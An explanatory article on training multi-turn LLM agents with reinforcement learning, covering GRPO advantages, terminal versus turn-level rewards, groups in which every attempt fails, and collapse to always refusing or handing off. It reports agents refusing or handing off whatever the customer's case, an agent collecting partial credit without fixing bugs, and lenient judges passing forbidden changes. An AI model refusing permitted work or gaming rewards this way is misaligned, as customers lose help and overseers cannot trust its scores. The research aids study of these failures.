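# Turn-level shaping and terminal rewards in training LLM agents, and collapse to always refusing or handing off

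## How an LLM agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its own attempts. The system tries a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. When developers first applied the method to large language models (LLMs), an attempt was usually a single reply to a prompt. An LLM agent works through a task in several steps, calling software tools and reading the results before it acts again. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, formally describes the single reply as a decision problem that ends after one step, whereas an agent acts many times, sees only part of the situation, and changes the situation by acting.

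When a task takes several steps, unlike a single reply, the trainer must choose whether to give the reward once, when the task ends, or at each step.

### A customer-service agent, turn by turn

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test that puts an LLM agent on an airline's customer-service desk. The agent gets a written rulebook and thirteen tools. Six change the airline's database, and the rest do things like look up a booking, search for flights or transfer the customer to a human. A second language model plays the customer.

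Suppose a customer wants a later flight. The agent asks for her user ID and reservation number, and she supplies them. It looks up the booking in the database, finds an unused economy ticket, and then searches for later flights. It proposes one with its price, because the rulebook requires the customer's explicit yes before any change. She agrees, the agent calls the tool that changes the reservation, and it writes to confirm. A turn is one message or tool call by the agent, together with the reply from the customer or the database, so this attempt takes six turns. The complete attempt is called a rollout. Real rollouts can be much longer. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 40 turns when they trained two models on this same airline desk in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*.

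Other customers' requests should end differently. If the ticket is basic economy, the agent should refuse to change the flight because the rulebook forbids it. If the customer has already flown the first leg and wants to cancel the rest, the agent should hand off to a human because it lacks the authority to cancel. Often the agent can't tell which case applies until it does the lookup. Refusing and handing off both leave the database unchanged, and both are safe actions, meaning they end the task at little or no risk of penalty.

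### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Researchers call the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, a policy. (The airline's own policies are "the rulebook" here, to keep the two apart.) After the lookup, the policy might give a probability of 60% to searching for flights, 25% to handing off and 15% to refusing. Training changes those numbers by changing the model's weights, and the usual recipe for doing so is the policy gradient. In the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, use for agents with many turns, it reads:

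∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, J is the expected reward, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than some baseline. The algorithm samples rollouts, multiplies the direction for each action taken by the advantage, and averages the results, as E indicates. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. An action that the policy never tries is never included in the average, however good it would have been.

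Without the baseline, a reward of 0 or 1 would reinforce successful attempts without discouraging failed ones. Subtracting a baseline discourages below-average attempts and makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The older standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which most of the experiments on LLM agents now use in some version. GRPO samples G rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other:

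Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers to a mathematics question; Modecrua and colleagues used four rollouts per airline task. Four is enough to see how the formula works. Say the customer with the changeable economy ticket meets the same agent four times:

| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
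|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking, gets a yes, makes the right change | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Looks up the booking, changes it to the wrong flight | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Looks up the booking, refuses | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Hands off at once | 0 | −0.58 |

The four rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5. The advantages add up to zero. With two successes out of four, they would have been +1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Dr. GRPO among GRPO's successors. This variant drops the division to remove a bias, so the advantages with one success would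 be 0.75 and −0.25. Under either formula, if all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. The lookup in rollout 2 was correct, but that rollout's negative advantage still pushes its probability down, along with that of the mistake that followed. Three rollouts contain the lookup, though, and their advantages add up to about +0.58, so overall the update makes looking up the booking more likely. If rollout 4 had also begun with a lookup, the effects of the four rollouts would have roughly cancelled out, and the agent would have learned almost nothing about lookups from this customer. Working out which steps contributed to the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer.

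Clipping and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keep the policy from moving too far. Clipping each update prevents a single batch of rollouts from shifting a token's probability by much. The KL penalty applies throughout training and discourages the policy from moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training subtracts β times the KL divergence from the objective. This divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over outputs drawn from the trained policy, where π is the trained policy's probability for an output and π_ref is the reference model's. The penalty is intended to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the behaviour it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

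The strength of the KL penalty depends on β. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, and Modecrua and colleagues tried values from 0.04 to 0.2. Imagine an agent that hands off 5% of its customers before training and 90% after. If handing off is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, the divergence is about 2.4. At β = 0.04, that gives a penalty of roughly 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a success. GRPO applies the penalty token by token, so the real figure depends on the length of the output. A penalty of that size slows a drift toward handing off, but a modest gain in reward can outweigh it. In some versions, such as the iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy replaces the reference model at the start of each round, so the penalty then measures drift from that newer policy.

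### Where the reward comes from

A terminal reward is a score for the whole rollout, given at its end. On the airline desk, a program can compute it. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the rulebook and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. The program gives a 1 if the database matches that state and the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, and a 0 otherwise. This check is fast and hard to dispute, but it covers only the outcome, so an agent that makes the right change without waiting for the customer's confirmation still gets a 1, even though it broke the rulebook.

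A working airline has no answer key for each conversation, so a developer can use a judge, a language model that reads the transcript and scores it. Developers can also use a program and a judge at different stages of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a stage of reasoning training that used only rule-checked rewards, and a later stage added scores from preference models for helpfulness and safety.

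The two kinds of terminal reward often disagree on customer-service tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations from a later version of the same benchmark and scored each with the program and with a judge. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the program on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing either score. According to their labels, weighted to represent the full set, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. The program made fewer errors, wrongly passing 7.0% and wrongly failing 11.2%.

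The main judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. It passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators found that the agent had made a forbidden change, while the strongest judge that Im tried passed 6 of them. These judges scored finished conversations and nobody trained an agent on their verdicts, so the effect on training is an inference. If such a judge scored the four rollouts in the table above and passed each failure independently with the same 92% probability, it would give all four full marks almost four times in five. The scores would then no longer distinguish the rollout in which the agent made the right change from the other three.

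Turn-level rewards are scores for single turns, and a program or a judge can supply them as well. Zhang and colleagues write the general scheme as a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for progress at a given step, and zero elsewhere. Modecrua and colleagues began with a price list for the airline desk:

- 1.0 for a tool call that exactly matches the answer key, and 0.5 to 0.99 for a near match
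- 0.3 for a lookup
- 0.1 for any other change to the database
- 0 for an ordinary message
- −0.1 for an error, and −0.2 for repeating a call

The algorithm then compares turns as well as whole rollouts. In the paper's starting method, a turn's advantage is the sum of the normalized turn rewards from that turn to the end of the rollout, plus the advantage from the terminal reward. The lookup in rollout 2 now gets its own reward, whatever happens afterwards. Rewards like these, added to the task's reward to guide learning, are called shaping terms. Their values are the designer's guesses about which steps help, and a wrong guess affects the gradient just as a right one does.

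### What counts as collapse

Collapse here means a change during training that leaves the policy giving nearly the same kind of response, such as a refusal or a handoff, whatever the task. The airline agent has collapsed if it hands off customers whether they have a changeable ticket, have a basic economy ticket or are in mid-journey.

The literature also uses "collapse" for a loss of variety in wording. Entropy measures this variety as −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is high when many continuations are likely and near zero when one dominates. "Entropy collapse" means that entropy falls quickly and the model settles on narrow patterns of text. An agent could transfer every customer to a human, whatever the request, and still have healthy entropy because it varies its wording. Entropy can also fall while an agent improves. Xu and colleagues show a training run in which it fell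 from 1.2 to 0.3 while rewards kept rising. They argue that in tasks with many turns the greater danger is entropy that swings up and down.

A correct refusal is not collapse either, and no single conversation can settle which of the two an observer is looking at. Im sorts conversations by two facts, whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one:

| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
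|---|---|---|
| Task called for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task called for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

A selective agent fills mainly the top left and bottom right cells. A collapsed agent that never acts fills the whole right-hand column, because it correctly refuses some requests but also fails to act for every customer it should have helped. The table counts both refusals and hand-offs as "no change", so telling an agent that always refuses from one that always hands off requires reading the conversations.

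Average reward can hide a collapse to always refusing or handing off. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of Yao and colleagues. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty agent passed those tasks because their correct outcome is an unchanged database. On the retail tasks of the same benchmark, an empty rollout passes only 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). The reward for never acting therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Coverage, the share of tasks on which the agent acts or answers instead of taking a safe action, distinguishes the empty agent from one that acts, because the empty agent's coverage is zero. Full coverage would also be wrong, since an ideal agent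 would change the database in only about 62% of the airline tasks.

Training raises two questions. The first is how learning starts when an untrained agent may almost never complete the task, and so almost never earn the terminal reward. The second is whether the trained agent chooses between changing the booking, refusing and handing off based on the customer's case, or has settled on whatever behavior the rewards happened to favor. The evidence on both comes mostly from controlled experiments in 2025 and 2026 on small open-weight models, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to the largest commercial agents.

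## Why a reward given only at the end may teach nothing at first

An untrained agent on the airline desk may try the same booking change eight times and fail every time. A group of rollouts of one task in which none succeeds is an all-fail group. Each attempt earns 0, which is also the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the eight rollouts add nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also 0, so GRPO software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) An attempt that went wrong only in the final tool call gets the same zero advantage as one that never looked up the booking.

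The level of the shared score doesn't matter either. If a judge gives every failed conversation 2 out of 10, the mean is 2 and all eight advantages are zero. A penalty of −1 for each failure has the same result. If the judge gave some conversations 2 and others 3, the advantages would no longer be zero, but dividing by the standard deviation would magnify a difference that may be noise.

In PPO, the advantage also shrinks to zero, but more slowly. This happens once the value network has learned to predict failure, because a failed attempt then earns the reward the network predicted.

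### How often a group ties

Suppose each rollout of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. When rewards are only 0 or 1, a group can't tie in any other way, so the chance that every advantage is zero is the sum, a formula that Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, also give:

P(all advantages zero) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

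For eight rollouts and p = 0.5, that is 1/256 + 1/256, or about 0.8%. At lower success rates the first term vanishes and the second takes over:

| Success rate p | Tied groups, G = 8 | Tied groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |

Larger groups help only if p is above zero. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts takes eight times as much compute, and if the agent succeeds once in a hundred tries, more than half the groups are still tied.

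When one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. At p = 0.01, though, only about one group in thirteen contains a success, and the other twelve also use compute.

Measured rates of all-fail groups are high, at least in mathematics, where most of the counting has happened. Agrawal and colleagues trained two models from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, and counted the problems on which every sampled answer was wrong:

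| Model and problem set | Before training | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

The share hardly moves, as expected if training mostly improves performance on problems the model can already solve sometimes. All-fail groups also make training noisier. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *GHPO* that the number of tasks with a usable signal can vary widely between updates, so some updates use far fewer comparisons than others.

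*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. It correlated the share of all-fail problems with each version's test score relative to the better of the two. The correlation was strong, at −0.86, so more all-fail problems went with worse results. But it comes from only two training methods, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations. It also can't show whether all-fail problems lead to worse performance or result from it, because a weaker model fails more problems to begin with.

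### Rare success and no success

A reward given only at the end can teach a model much more if the model occasionally succeeds than if it never does. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted 156 hardware-coding problems by how often a model solved them before reinforcement learning. The group with pass rates under 20% improved the most, but ten problems stayed at 0% in every evaluation, before and after training.

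A flat reward curve is therefore hard to interpret. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models on families of coding problems that they had failed in every one of many attempts. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to near-perfect levels. The training included aids such as a warm-up stage with denser rewards and a curriculum of easier problems, so the result doesn't show that training for longer is enough by itself.

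*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes an early run that received a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps and learned nothing. Another run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, had zero reward on 70% of its steps but learned steadily from the rest. Verma had already written the order to stop it before discovering this. Verma recommends logging the share of groups with mixed results from the first step, because average reward can't distinguish the two cases and this measure can.

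Verma's clearest agent example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in software repositories. A 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 of them, running commands over several turns, and a program ran the repository's tests at the end. After five rounds of repairs to an unstable setup, the sixth version, SW6, ran smoothly to step 146 but didn't get better at fixing bugs. Only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test. If that 5% were spread evenly over the bugs, a terminal reward for passing a test would be zero for every rollout in about 66% of groups of eight. Verma reports that the highest rewards kept coming from the same few bugs, which would make that percentage higher.

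SW6 did have a gradient, because Verma had added partial credit for steps such as running commands and producing a code change. The model collected that credit without fixing more bugs. Verma first blames how rarely the tests passed, but also lists the small set of tasks, the size of the model and the lack of any check before the end of a rollout. We can't separate the effects of these possible causes from a single run.

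### An action that the agent almost never tries

Groups of rollouts can have mixed results and still provide no signal about the action that matters. Suppose the airline agent has a calculator but works out fare differences in its head and gets half of them right. Fewer than 1% of its groups of eight will tie, so almost every group contributes a gradient. But suppose the agent calls the calculator in only one rollout in a thousand. With eight tasks per update and eight rollouts per task, only about one update in sixteen will include a calculator call. The other updates only compare rollouts that used mental arithmetic.

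When the agent does call the calculator, the rollout may still fail for an unrelated reason, such as a wrong date, and the negative advantage then makes calculator calls even rarer. Success also changes little at first, because an update that doubles the odds of an action raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 0.1% to only 0.2%. So an agent can keep improving at a mediocre habit without learning a better one, and this can't be detected from its rising reward.

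Making the agent more random may not help it find its first success. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. In one run they added an entropy bonus, and in another they loosened the clipping so that rare successes could move the policy further. Both changes raised entropy sharply, but neither made noticeably more problems solvable than plain training did. Choosing next words more randomly seldom produces a new way of solving a problem. Rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right did no better, since that reward is also zero when every attempt fails.

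### Four methods on a task with no successes

Several newer algorithms are designed to help when success is rare, by scoring individual steps or by encouraging varied attempts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested three of them and a plain baseline on a puzzle that their model never solved.

The puzzle is a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each of length ten, joined at a central node. The prompt lists the connections as jumbled pairs of numbers, names the centre and the tip of one branch, and asks for the path between them. A program gives a 1 for the right path and a 0 for anything else. Outside knowledge doesn't help, and the experimenters can set the difficulty exactly by changing the number and length of the branches. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could reason in text before answering and made five attempts at each puzzle.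 Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out the usual fix of first training the model on worked solutions.

They compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, the baseline, uses only the terminal reward.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success. To estimate that chance, the model finishes the attempt three times from the point before the step and three times from the point after it.
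- Progress Rewards scores steps in the same way, but a separate model, called the prover, finishes the attempts. The algorithm adds these scores to the signal from the terminal reward.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage variety.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero on new puzzles. VinePPO and Progress Rewards take about five times as long per iteration, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran them for about five times as long, but their success rate was still zero. Faulty code probably didn't cause this, because all four methods learned to solve a smaller puzzle, with three branches of length three, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO on that puzzle.

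The two step-scoring methods fail because of how they define a step's score:

score of a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

V is the share of completions from that point that end in success. If no completion succeeds, V is zero everywhere and each score is 0 − 0, so a first move along the right branch gets the same zero as a wrong one. The method divides credit for success among the steps that led to it, so it can't reward any step until some completion succeeds. A program that rewards an external milestone, such as retrieving the right booking, can reward progress before then.

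Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. Because these provers' completions sometimes succeeded, their step scores were non-zero about 50% and 60% of the time. The model still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model in training, so steps scored well because the prover could finish from them, even though the weaker model couldn't. They didn't test that explanation separately. The result does show that a non-zero gradient isn't enough, because it also has to favour steps that the model can build on.

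Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed in a different way. Because nearly every attempt failed, it put large negative weights on the failures, and the model again ended up repeating characters. A stronger KL penalty early in training prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

### Which easier tasks unlock learning

Changing the training puzzles worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model on equal parts hard puzzles and puzzles with five branches of length five, which it could sometimes solve. With this mixture, plain Dr. GRPO learned the hard puzzles too, using only the terminal reward. Training on the five-by-five puzzles alone produced the 65% prover, and training on the mixture produced the 85% prover.

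Two other kinds of easy puzzle did not help. With two branches of length five in the mixture, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which does not work when there are ten. With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections, and showed no sign of backtracking from a wrong branch on the harder graphs. In both runs the average training reward stalled near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the puzzles and none of the hard half.

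An easier task therefore has to be solvable at the start and also require the method that the hard task needs. Outside a toy puzzle, it is difficult to tell in advance which tasks meet both conditions. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest including every available difficulty, and when they mixed all four kinds of puzzle in equal parts, the model learned all of them. The airline desk also has unhelpful easy tasks. An agent can pass a task by refusing whenever the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and practice on those tasks teaches it nothing about how to change a booking.

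Qu and colleagues got a less encouraging result with real mathematics problems. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. At first it improved faster on the hard problems than it did when trained on them alone, but it then levelled off at a lower level. When the added problems were easier, with a success rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of problems where it earns none. In a small demonstration with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem slowed it less, but progress was still slow.

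A difference in how much the problems have in common could explain both findings. The same search procedure solves every star puzzle, so practice on a middling one helps with the hard one, but two competition problems may have little in common beyond their topic. On this reading, the mathematics problems behaved like the two-branch puzzles, where the model learned only the easy half. Requests to an airline desk probably fall somewhere in between, since most begin with the same lookups and then diverge, but neither experiment involved an agent working over many turns.

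Qu and colleagues' own remedy is to make the hard problems temporarily easier by giving the model the opening of a human-written solution. They use the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once, and train on an equal mix of problems with and without this help. The model then solved more of the hard problems unaided than it did after plain training or after training with easy problems mixed in. The method requires a human-written solution to each problem it makes easier.

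### What happens to the policy in the meantime

A policy can still change when its rewards give it no signal. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus are separate terms in the training objective, and they still have gradients when all the advantages in a batch are zero. Agrawal and colleagues note that an update on such a batch pulls the policy toward the reference model and can undo some of what it has learned.

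In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw agents deteriorate during training on small game-like tasks. Most of the agents were Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters. In one task, a choice between two gambles, the agents at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option might pay, but later repeated the same few phrases. The paper calls this the "echo trap", in which training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that happened to earn reward, the rollouts become more alike, and the agents stop exploring.

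The spread of rewards within groups often fell before the average reward did. In a PPO run on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, the spread dropped sharply around step 40, while performance was still close to its best. The average reward collapsed around step 90. So an agent that has got past groups in which every attempt fails can still lose the learning signal later, when the rewards within a group are tied.

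Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a form of collapse that is harder to spot. Their agents kept producing varied text for any one task, so entropy looked healthy, but the reasoning no longer depended on which task it was. They call this template collapse and detect it with a matching test, which picks the task in the batch under which the model would have been most likely to write a given piece of reasoning. If the reasoning depends on the task, the test usually picks the right one. With 64 tasks in the batch and fully collapsed reasoning, it is right about 1.6% of the time, which is chance. The test covers what the agent writes before it acts, so it can detect collapse before the actions become uniform.

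*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to the relative sizes of two gradients. When the researchers sorted tasks by how much rewards varied within each group, the gradient from the task reward grew with the variation, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. The KL and entropy gradient therefore dominates on tasks with little variation, and it applies the same pressure to every response whatever the task. The paper argues that, over many updates, this pressure removes the differences between responses to different tasks.

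To test the role of reward variation directly, they trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and let each learn from only one quarter of the tasks at every step:

| Tasks used for training | Success rate | Dependence on the task | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reward variation | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
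| Least reward variation | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The first and last agents have similar entropy, so monitoring entropy alone would not have shown that one succeeds about twice as often and that its reasoning depends more on the task.

This is good evidence that low reward variation harms an agent, but weaker evidence that the KL and entropy terms cause the harm. If they did, weakening them should restore the dependence on the task. But when *RAGEN-2* varied the strength of both terms, entropy changed much more than dependence did, and the agents rarely improved clearly. Verma's first SWE-bench run, SW1, had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so neither term can have caused its collapse. Almost every rollout failed, and within about 30 steps entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma thinks the model fell back on a short, safe output because it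 couldn't reach the reward, and blames the combination of rare successes, the all-or-nothing reward and the form of clipping.

Both *RAGEN* papers recommend training only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts. In the earlier one, dropping the least varied quarter of tasks kept a FrozenLake run stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and dropping half prevented the collapse. In the later one, a similar filter raised the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter PPO agent on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, though it lowered a GRPO agent's result on FrozenLake by three points. Filtering protects what the agent has already learned, but it also discards every group of attempts that all fail, so the agent doesn't train on the tasks it can't yet do.

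## How turn-level rewards get an agent to use its actions

A turn-level reward can make an all-fail group useful by scoring some failures above others. Suppose the airline agent completes a booking change in 1% of attempts but looks up the right booking in 20%. With only a terminal reward, all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward 92% of the time. If the lookup also earns a reward, this happens mainly when none of the eight contains the lookup, or about 17% of the time. Training on most groups then makes the lookup more likely, even if the agent has never completed the task.

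A turn-level reward works only if the agent sometimes takes the rewarded step, so the designer has to find a step that the untrained agent already takes occasionally and that a program or judge can recognize.

### What a turn can earn a reward for

The simplest check is whether the agent's output is a valid tool call that runs without an error. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, gave a reward of 0.2 for this when they trained an agent to answer trivia questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The check requires only the tool's error messages, but a pointless search can also pass it.

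Some designers therefore add conditions to the bonus. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, gives a bonus for a tool call only if the call succeeds, does more than read information, and has not already appeared in the rollout with the same arguments. The last condition prevents an agent from collecting the bonus by repeating a call. On the airline desk, though, the same rule would give no bonus for looking up the booking, because a lookup only reads information.

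A stricter check compares the agent's call with an expert's. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a baseline method that gives 1 if the format, the tool's name and all its arguments match a recorded call, and 0 otherwise. *DeepTool* (2026) also rewards a match with the expert's action, but lets the agent reach it through different reasoning. Both methods split an expert's rollout into single-turn exercises that each start from the expert's history. One recorded solution then yields a training signal for every turn, and an early mistake can't affect later turns. But the method needs an expert solution for each task, an exact match penalizes a different call that would have worked, and the agent gets no practice at correcting its own errors.

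A verifiable milestone measures progress instead of form. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of another 0.5 if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the search results, however the agent had worded its query. The airline equivalent would be a reward for retrieving the customer's booking. This kind of reward works only if the designer knows what the agent should find and a program can recognize it.

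When no program can recognize a useful turn, a judge model can score it. For longer search tasks, Wei and colleagues gave a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model the question, the correct answer and the whole attempt, and asked it to score every turn. The model was told to give 0.1 for correct format (or −0.2 for incorrect format) and 0.3 for relevant information, and to subtract 0.1 for each search so far, including the current one. With correct format, a helpful first search scores 0.3, a helpful third search scores 0.1, and an unhelpful second search scores −0.1. The search penalty has to be small, because 0.1 per search made training steadier but 0.3 lowered accuracy.

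Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL) uses a judge in the same role. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* for agents that hold long conversations in speech and text, where it is hard to tell from a single final score which turn went wrong. A judge is the most flexible of these scorers, but it may be as lenient with single turns as Im's judges were with whole airline conversations. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, also point out that TARL's numerical scores can't show what was wrong with a turn.

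For a learned process reward, developers train a model to score turns. The model needs examples of good and bad turns, and its scores are only as reliable as those examples. In Wei and colleagues' comparison of search agents, an agent trained with one such method, PPR, answered 39.3% of questions correctly, while their own agent with the prompted judge answered 44.7% correctly. They copied the PPR figure from its original paper, so other differences in training could explain the gap.

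### Passing credit to turns that earn nothing

A useful turn may earn no reward itself. For example, when an agent has to guess what a user is thinking of, a good question narrows the possibilities, but only the correct guess earns a reward. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of passing credit back to such turns. They built eight environments in which an agent interacts with a simulated user, and trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of them.

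Suppose a rollout has two useful questions and then a correct guess, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The schemes turn these into the following credits, with a discount of 0.9 per turn chosen for illustration:

| Scheme | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted future rewards | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Exponential mapping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

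Exponential mapping rescales each turn's reward to between 0.5 and 1, so a turn that earns 0 still gets 0.5. None of the schemes can help if every turn of every rollout earns 0, because they only redistribute or rescale rewards from the environment.

Raw rewards quickly led to collapse. *UserRL* computes a turn's advantage by subtracting the group's average score for whole rollouts from the turn's credit, then dividing by the standard deviation. When that average is positive, a question with a credit of 0 gets a negative advantage, so training discourages the questions that made the guess possible.

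The other schemes differed less from one another than Qian and colleagues had reason to expect. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the eight environments with constant credit, 0.554 with discounted credit and 0.534 with exponential mapping. How the whole rollout was scored mattered more. All three runs discounted later rewards, so a rollout scored higher if it made progress early. When Qian and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, the constant-credit result fell to 0.508. The smaller model's result dropped similarly, from 0.527 to 0.466.

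The environment closest to the airline desk uses tasks from Yao and colleagues' benchmark, and the pattern does not hold there. The larger model solved 35 of 165 tasks with the simple sum and 30 with discounting, while the smaller one solved 22 with the simple sum and 33 with discounting.

### The multi-turn GRPO advantage

Wei and colleagues also extended GRPO with a turn-by-turn advantage, much like the one that Modecrua and colleagues started from on the airline desk. For turn k of rollout i, in a task with K turns, it is:

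A(i, k) = Σₗ α^(l−k) · Aᴵ(i, l) + α^(K−k) · Aᴼ(i), with l running from k to K−1

Aᴵ(i, l) is the intermediate advantage, which is the difference between the reward for turn l and the group's mean for that turn, divided by the standard deviation. Aᴼ(i) is the outcome advantage, which applies the same calculation to the terminal reward. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a turn's credit depends on what happens later. Every token in a turn gets the same total, and the last turn gets only the outcome advantage.

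Take a shortened airline task with three turns. Looking up the right booking in turn 1 earns 1, and so does searching for flights on the right date in turn 2. Four attempts all fail:

| Rollout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | Searches the right date | Books the wrong flight | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Looks up the booking | Searches the wrong date | Books the wrong flight | 1, 0 |
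| 3 | Guesses a booking number | Guesses again | Refuses | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Greets the customer | Apologizes | Hands off | 0, 0 |

The turn 1 rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the intermediate advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. For turn 2 they are +1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for the others. The outcome advantages are all zero. With α = 1, rollout 1's lookup gets 1 + 1.73, or 2.73. The last column shows what ordinary GRPO would do if it merged the same rewards into one total per rollout:

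| Rollout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Every turn, if merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.73 | +1.73 | 0 | +1.51 |
| 2 | +0.42 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 3 | −1.58 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4 | −1.58 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |

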